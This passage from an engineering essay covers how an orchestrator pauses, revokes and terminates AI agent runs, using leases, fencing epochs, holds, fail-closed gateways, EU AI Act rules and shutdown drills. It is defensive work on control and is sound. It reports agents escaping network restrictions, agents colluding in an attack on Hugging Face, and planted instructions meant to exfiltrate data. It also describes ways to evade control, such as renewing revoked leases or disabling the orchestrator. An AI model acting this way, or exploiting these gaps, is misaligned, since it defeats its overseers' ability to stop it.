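| Refuse with a general warning | −10.5% |
| Refuse, state the broken rule and point to permitted data | +6.5% |

All three reduced successful attacks to about zero, so the explanation did not measurably reduce safety. The test put stopping at a disadvantage, though, because planted instructions make violations common and nobody restarted a run after a stop. The explanations also came from rules written for each task. On another benchmark, overly strict rules lowered one model's success.

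The case for an immediate stop is strongest when an attacker controls the agent. The attacker's text stays in the conversation after a refusal, each new attempt is another chance to find a gap in the rules, and the explanation for the refusal may help find one. Check Point wants hijacked agents stopped immediately and automatically because people can't react in time. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a hard stop that cuts network connections, ends the running software and revokes keys, and calls it disruptive but sometimes necessary.

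Redirection seems the better default for a single refused action, provided every effect has to pass through the gateway. If the billing agent tries to write to a forbidden field, the gateway can name the permitted one. If the agent starts using credentials it found in a customer's notes, the orchestrator should kill it. Many cases will fall between these two, and the gateway can't always distinguish harmless repeated attempts from an attack. A limit on refusals would help. For example, the orchestrator could pause the run for review after three in a row.

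### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act doesn't define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what one would be for its own system. A kill that left half-written records or abandoned locks would be hard to defend under that wording.

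The duty doesn't apply yet. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) quotes a claim that the Act "now requires" a safe halt, but an amending regulation that took effect the same day, 27 July 2026, set later dates. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

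The duty applies to systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also limit the requirement for certain products if other EU law protects people at least as well.

Most company agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act doesn't list moving billing records as a high-risk use, so the company in the example could lawfully run its migration without a safe halt. An agent that decided which of those customers could get credit would need a safe halt.

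## What lease-based control requires of the orchestrator

Granting a clean-up lease, freezing queues and killing processes all require an accurate list of what belongs to the run. The orchestrator has to keep that list and control who may act, even when people give conflicting orders or its own machines fail.

### A register of runs and a lease for every segment

The orchestrator needs a durable register, a database that survives crashes and lists every part of every run, from sub-agents to timers. Each entry should include:

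- the entry that started it and the grant it relies on
- its epoch, lease and expiry time
- the gateways and services where it can have effects
- a way to stop it, such as a process number or a remote task's ID
- a way to complete or undo its work
- the person responsible for it

A run may execute in several segments, for instance before and after it waits for an approval, and each segment needs its own lease. A developer can easily miss one. Netresearch's *ADR-141* (2026), a design decision record for software that runs agents within the TYPO3 website system, describes how only segments that took work from a queue held leases, while nothing outside the test suite put work in the queue. Runs that needed approval paused before writing, then wrote in the resumed segment, after the resume code had erased the lease.

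In Netresearch's software, every segment now takes a lease when it starts, and a guard blocks any write from a segment without one. Netresearch considered sending all interactive work through the queue instead, but a resumed run continues from saved state and would have bypassed it. The guard also covers new code, because a developer who forgets the lease gets an error instead of an uncontrolled write. This adds one database update per step. The software still can't distinguish a write that finished just before a crash from one that the crash interrupted, so it retries neither.

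### Who renews a lease

An agent can request a renewal, but the orchestrator has to decide whether to grant it. If the agent's own activity extended its lease, a runaway agent could keep its lease by staying busy.

Marcus's *Resilience and Task Recovery System* describes leases that do work this way, because they serve a different purpose, detecting dead agents. Marcus coordinates coding agents, and any call an agent makes to Marcus's tools extends its lease. If an agent makes no call for 75 to 150 seconds, depending on the stage of the task, a monitor that runs every minute can give the task to another agent. In the documentation's example, an agent dies 55 seconds into a task. The monitor recovers the task two minutes later, and another agent soon continues from the dead agent's saved code.

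If the agent was only slow, its next progress report creates a new lease. That is sensible for crash recovery because it saves good work, but it would defeat a revocation. If an operator deleted an agent's lease, the agent could get a new one by reporting progress.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the internet company Cloudflare in which the system sets a maximum lifetime and a ceiling on permissions before the task starts. Each renewal checks the original ceiling again and can't extend the lifetime or restore a permission that the system has removed. An orchestrator should apply the same limits and also refuse renewal if the segment's epoch is out of date or its parent has lost its lease.

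### Six states of a run

The register should give every run one of six states.

| State | What the gateways allow | Processes | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Everything in the lease | Running | Paused, draining, revoked |
| Paused | Nothing | Kept, with the model idle | Active, draining, revoked |
| Draining | Clean-up only | Running until clean-up ends | Revoked |
| Revoked | Nothing | Perhaps still running | Terminated, unknown |
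| Terminated | Nothing | Ended, with evidence that no effect can follow | None |
| Unknown | Nothing | Perhaps still running | Revoked, terminated |

A revoked run becomes terminated if Zhu and Wang's verdict is "stopped" and unknown if it is "cannot tell". A run that completes its task also goes through draining, because somebody still has to close its tokens and timers. A revoked run cannot become active again, so the orchestrator continues the work by starting a new run under a new grant. Silverlock's design similarly returns a removed permission only in a newly authorised task.

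The state describes what the orchestrator has ordered, which may differ from what the processes are doing. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose reporting an agent's lifecycle, health, task and governance separately, so that a quarantined agent can also appear as running. Their server marks an agent as unreachable when its heartbeats stop. A state set by an operator or a guardrail overrides the agent's own report, and the server keeps every change in an append-only history. The protocol is a draft for discussion, but the separation would help here. From an entry such as "revoked; process last seen running 12 seconds ago", an engineer can tell that the run has been revoked and that its process may still be running.

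### A full stop, step by step

1. **Refuse renewals.** The orchestrator records the stop and its reason in the register. From then on, no lease of the run can last beyond its current term.
2. **Raise the epoch.** This happens in the same database transaction as step 1, so that a crash can't leave one done without the other.
3. **Fence the gateways.** Every gateway and service on the run's list starts refusing the old epoch and returns a receipt.
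4. **Cancel.** The orchestrator freezes queues, disables timers and webhooks, cancels remote tasks and asks processes to stop. It first disables any program that would start new work when the agent goes silent.
5. **Close or undo.** If the trigger allows clean-up, a trusted program completes or reverses the listed work under a clean-up lease with the new epoch.
6. **Kill.** The orchestrator ends every remaining process that belongs only to this run. Shared workers keep running for their other users.
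7. **Collect evidence.** The orchestrator compares the register with the records of the services where effects occur, and marks the run as terminated or unknown.

The fences come before cancellation because running code may ignore a cancellation. No step may depend on the model's cooperation, because a model that has gone wrong may also fail to stop when instructed.

If a gateway sends no receipt, the orchestrator should continue with the later steps while it retries. After a security alarm, it should also save the run's files, logs and refused calls before killing anything, since investigators will need them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends taking evidence from the receiving system's log and treating the agent's account of what it did as a claim. For the billing run, that means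 checking the billing database and the mail service's delivery records.

### When orders conflict

Several triggers can apply to a run at once. The simplest way to combine them is to give each its own hold, a restriction that stays until somebody with the right to lift it does so. If $L$ is the set of actions in the current lease, $H$ the set of holds and $A_h$ the actions that hold $h$ still permits, then the run may take action $a$ only if

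$$a \in L \cap \bigcap_{h \in H} A_h.$$

**A budget top-up during a security stop** does not let the run resume. A manager who adds $20 lifts the budget hold, which permits only closing calls, but the gateway still refuses every call because the security hold permits none.

**If a user revokes access during clean-up**, the orchestrator narrows what the clean-up can do. Suppose the budget runs out, and an employee withdraws access while a program is finishing the three half-moved customer records. The orchestrator replaces the clean-up lease with one that relies only on the company's authority. The program can still finish the records, but it can no longer search the employee's mailbox for a missing invoice.

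**Two administrators may give opposite orders.** Suppose a run is paused at version 7 of its entry in the register. One administrator orders a full stop, which creates version 8, while the other, still looking at version 7, clicks "resume". The orchestrator should accept a resume order only if it names the current version, so this one fails. Stop orders need no version, so if the resume arrives first, the run continues briefly but the stop still ends it. Silverlock's design likewise updates its shared state through a single writer or a version check.

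### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

More people should be able to pause a run than to restart it, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. A colleague who sees a billing agent sending wrong e-mails, but has no rights over it, could have a button that pauses the run and calls the engineer on duty. Only the engineer could then restart the run or end it. An automatic detector could have the same limited power as the colleague.

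Each hold should record who can lift it: the budget's owner for a spending limit, the policy's owner for a ban and security staff for an alarm. After a user revokes access, only a new grant from that user can restore it. An agent should never be able to lift a hold on itself.

In October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including a demanding standard for restarts. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these organisations should verify that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and leadership should accept the remaining risk. An engineer's approval is probably enough to restart a billing run that stopped on a false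 alarm.

When OpenAI resumed research after a pause in 2026, it reviewed each workload separately. Some could resume under new controls, while others needed further changes. A single "resume all" button would make it easy to skip this review.

### Four published designs

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, keeps a register of research jobs. Each job gets an ID, which it sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), after somebody stops a job, its own code keeps running, but the engine refuses its next request.

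Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the engines because many teams write research code and change it often, while the inference code is more uniform. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the system caches earlier authorisations to handle the traffic. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running without the check, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The billing run's mail worker would keep sending after such a stop, as it would after a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act.

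Tallam's five-plane architecture covers more kinds of effect. One part of the system makes each decision, and four others carry it out by controlling network connections, credentials, the machines that run agents, and data. The system can pause, narrow, modify, defer or roll back an action, or refer it to a person, at seven points from the agent's plan to the final log entry. For low-risk actions, policy can let some parts act after the action has started and roll the action back if those parts fail, which would be a poor choice for e-mails. Tallam tested the program that makes decisions, which took only microseconds, but did not test the whole system with live agents.

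Silverlock covers timing in more detail. In one example, a finance agent requests a protected report, which the system withholds until every gateway has acknowledged tighter limits. When a planted instruction later tells the agent to send account data to an outside support desk, those limits already block the transfer. Silverlock notes that broad limits will also block harmless work, and it doesn't claim to solve the problem of one agent serving users with different permissions.

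| Design | What a stop withdraws | What can continue | If the control service fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Network, credential, machine or data access | Committed effects, until somebody reverses them | The action doesn't go ahead |
| Silverlock | Permissions across the whole task | Actions that the tighter limits still allow | Gateways refuse actions |
| Control Room | Model output for one job | The job's own code | Engines refuse requests |
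| Marcus | The agent's assignment to a task | The agent and its access | Leases don't expire if the monitor isn't running |

For the billing run, Silverlock's renewal rules would work well with Tallam's range of controls. Marcus's recovery instructions would also be useful, but only after a fence has stopped the old agent.

### When the orchestrator itself fails

If the orchestrator crashes during a stop, a standby copy has to finish it. The standby reads the register, finds each unfinished stop and continues from the last recorded step. Every step must therefore be safe to repeat. The standby's copy of the register must also be complete. If it is ten seconds out of date, the standby could renew the leases of a run that an administrator stopped five seconds before the crash. The register should therefore save a stop on a majority of its machines before confirming it.

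It is harder to handle two copies of the orchestrator acting as leader at once. Suppose orchestrator A freezes for 40 seconds. Orchestrator B takes over and revokes the billing run, and then A resumes and tries to renew the run's leases. Fencing tokens can block the renewal if each orchestrator gets a higher number when it takes over, the register rejects writes with an older number, and every renewal has to enter the register before it goes out. Gateways should check the number too, so that A can't remove a fence set by B.

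Each lease also needs a fixed expiry time. Otherwise, a renewal that A recorded before it froze could arrive 40 seconds late and still last a full minute.

### Renewals for 10,000 agents

If $N$ agents each renew halfway through a lease of $T$ seconds, the orchestrator handles $2N/T$ renewals a second. The last column assumes groups of four agents, as in the billing run, with one renewal per group.

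| Lease term | Renewals a second, 10,000 agents | Renewals a second, 2,500 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 minute | 333 | 83 |
| 10 minutes | 33 | 8 |

An outage is harder to handle than the normal load. With one-minute leases, each agent has between 30 and 60 seconds left when the service fails, so no agent loses access in the first 30 seconds. After 45 seconds about 5,000 agents have lost access, and after 60 seconds all 10,000 have.

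Suppose the service returns after 45 seconds and can handle 1,000 renewals a second. If all the agents retry every second, it receives ten times that many requests. Agents should therefore wait a random time between attempts, and the service should first renew the leases closest to expiry. The 5,000 leases still valid will expire at about 333 a second, so the service can renew them all in time. It can then turn to the expired ones, whose agents are paused. The service must process pending stop orders before any renewals, or it may renew a run that somebody tried to stop during the outage.

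Routine traffic can bring down a control system. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a service to collect more data about its systems, and within four minutes it had overloaded the software that manages OpenAI's clusters of machines. ChatGPT and other services were degraded or unavailable from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m., according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. An orchestrator should reserve separate capacity for stop orders so that logs and lease renewals can't crowd them out.

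### Failing closed or failing open

When gateways can't reach the orchestrator, they can refuse calls once leases expire (failing closed) or keep allowing them (failing open). In a ten-minute outage with 10,000 agents, failing closed would lose about 1,540 hours of agent time, since the average lease would last 45 seconds into the outage. Failing open would let a billing run revoked at the start of the outage make 1,200 calls instead of at most 120.

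Failing open lets an attacker who controls an agent keep it running by disabling the orchestrator, so it is harder to justify than it might seem if outages were always accidents and revocations were rare. Failing closed removes this incentive to disable the orchestrator, but it lets someone who wants to disrupt the company stop all its agents at once. Control Room, Silverlock and Tallam all fail closed. The US practices go further and call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

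Failing closed is the better default for writes, e-mails and private data. Agents could keep reading public web pages, provided the requests don't reveal anything private. Where refusal could hurt someone, as with a hospital's booking system, the company needs a manual or simpler automatic backup before it gives the work to agents.

### The stop window under each trigger

The billing run makes two calls a second and uses one-minute leases. Suppose a fence takes 5 seconds to reach the gateway and committed calls take up to 30 seconds to finish. After an emergency ban, the orchestrator needs 10 seconds to find the affected runs. The anomaly figures come from the earlier example, in which the agent wrote wrong amounts. All times are in seconds, and the last column assumes that the fence message never arrives.

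| Trigger | Detect | Decide | Cut | Finish | Window | Calls before the cut | Calls if the message is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency policy ban | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 140 |
| User revocation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 120 |
| Anomaly, engineer decides | 20 | 180 | 5 | 30 | 235 | 410 | 520 |
| Anomaly, automatic pause | 20 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 55 | 50 | 160 |
| Budget exhausted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

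The budget row applies if the gateway itself refuses the next reservation, which doesn't depend on a message that could be lost. If the company relied on a provider's cap with a ten-minute delay, the run could make 1,200 more calls. Where the trigger allows clean-up, that adds at most one minute and 30 actions.

Decision times can be much longer than three minutes. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI designed monitors to alert its teams within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they must pause the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If both steps took the full 30 minutes and Control Room took its full 35 seconds, an agent as fast as the billing run could make about 7,270 calls, only 70 of them during the technical delay.

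An incident in September took longer still. An agent in training used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as OpenAI put it in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. To avoid such confusion, the register should list in advance which alarms stop a run automatically and who decides what to do if the automatic stop fails.

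### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The drill should take place while the agents are working as a team, because testing them one by one can miss what they do together. In the July incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

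For the billing run, the company could hold a drill on a copy of both billing systems with invented customers and a test mail service:

1. Start the agent, its sub-agents and the mail worker at their normal pace, along with enough other runs to produce a realistic renewal load.
2. Create work that is easy to miss, such as a timer, a remote task, an e-mail already taken from the queue and a sub-agent that is offline with a saved token.
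3. Introduce a fault. For example, cut one gateway off from the orchestrator, freeze a worker thread or crash the orchestrator after it has raised the epoch.
4. Order the stop without warning the people who normally respond.
5. Watch the billing database and the test mailboxes for new effects, and keep watching until after the timer is due and the offline sub-agent has returned.
6. Check that the accountant's invoices, which use the same mail worker, still went out.

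Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a military logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments. That system would pass a drill that counted acknowledgements instead of effects.

The billing drill should fail if any ordinary effect begins after one minute plus the allowance for clock error has passed since the decision, because every lease has expired by then. It should also fail if the register shows "terminated" while work continues. A verdict of "unknown" is acceptable when the drill has deliberately hidden a gateway's records, because the orchestrator then lacks the evidence for a firmer verdict.

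One successful drill proves little, because even after 30 successes in a row under the same conditions, the true failure rate could be nearly 10% at 95% confidence. The company should therefore vary the fault each time and repeat the drill whenever it changes the agent framework, the gateways or the model.
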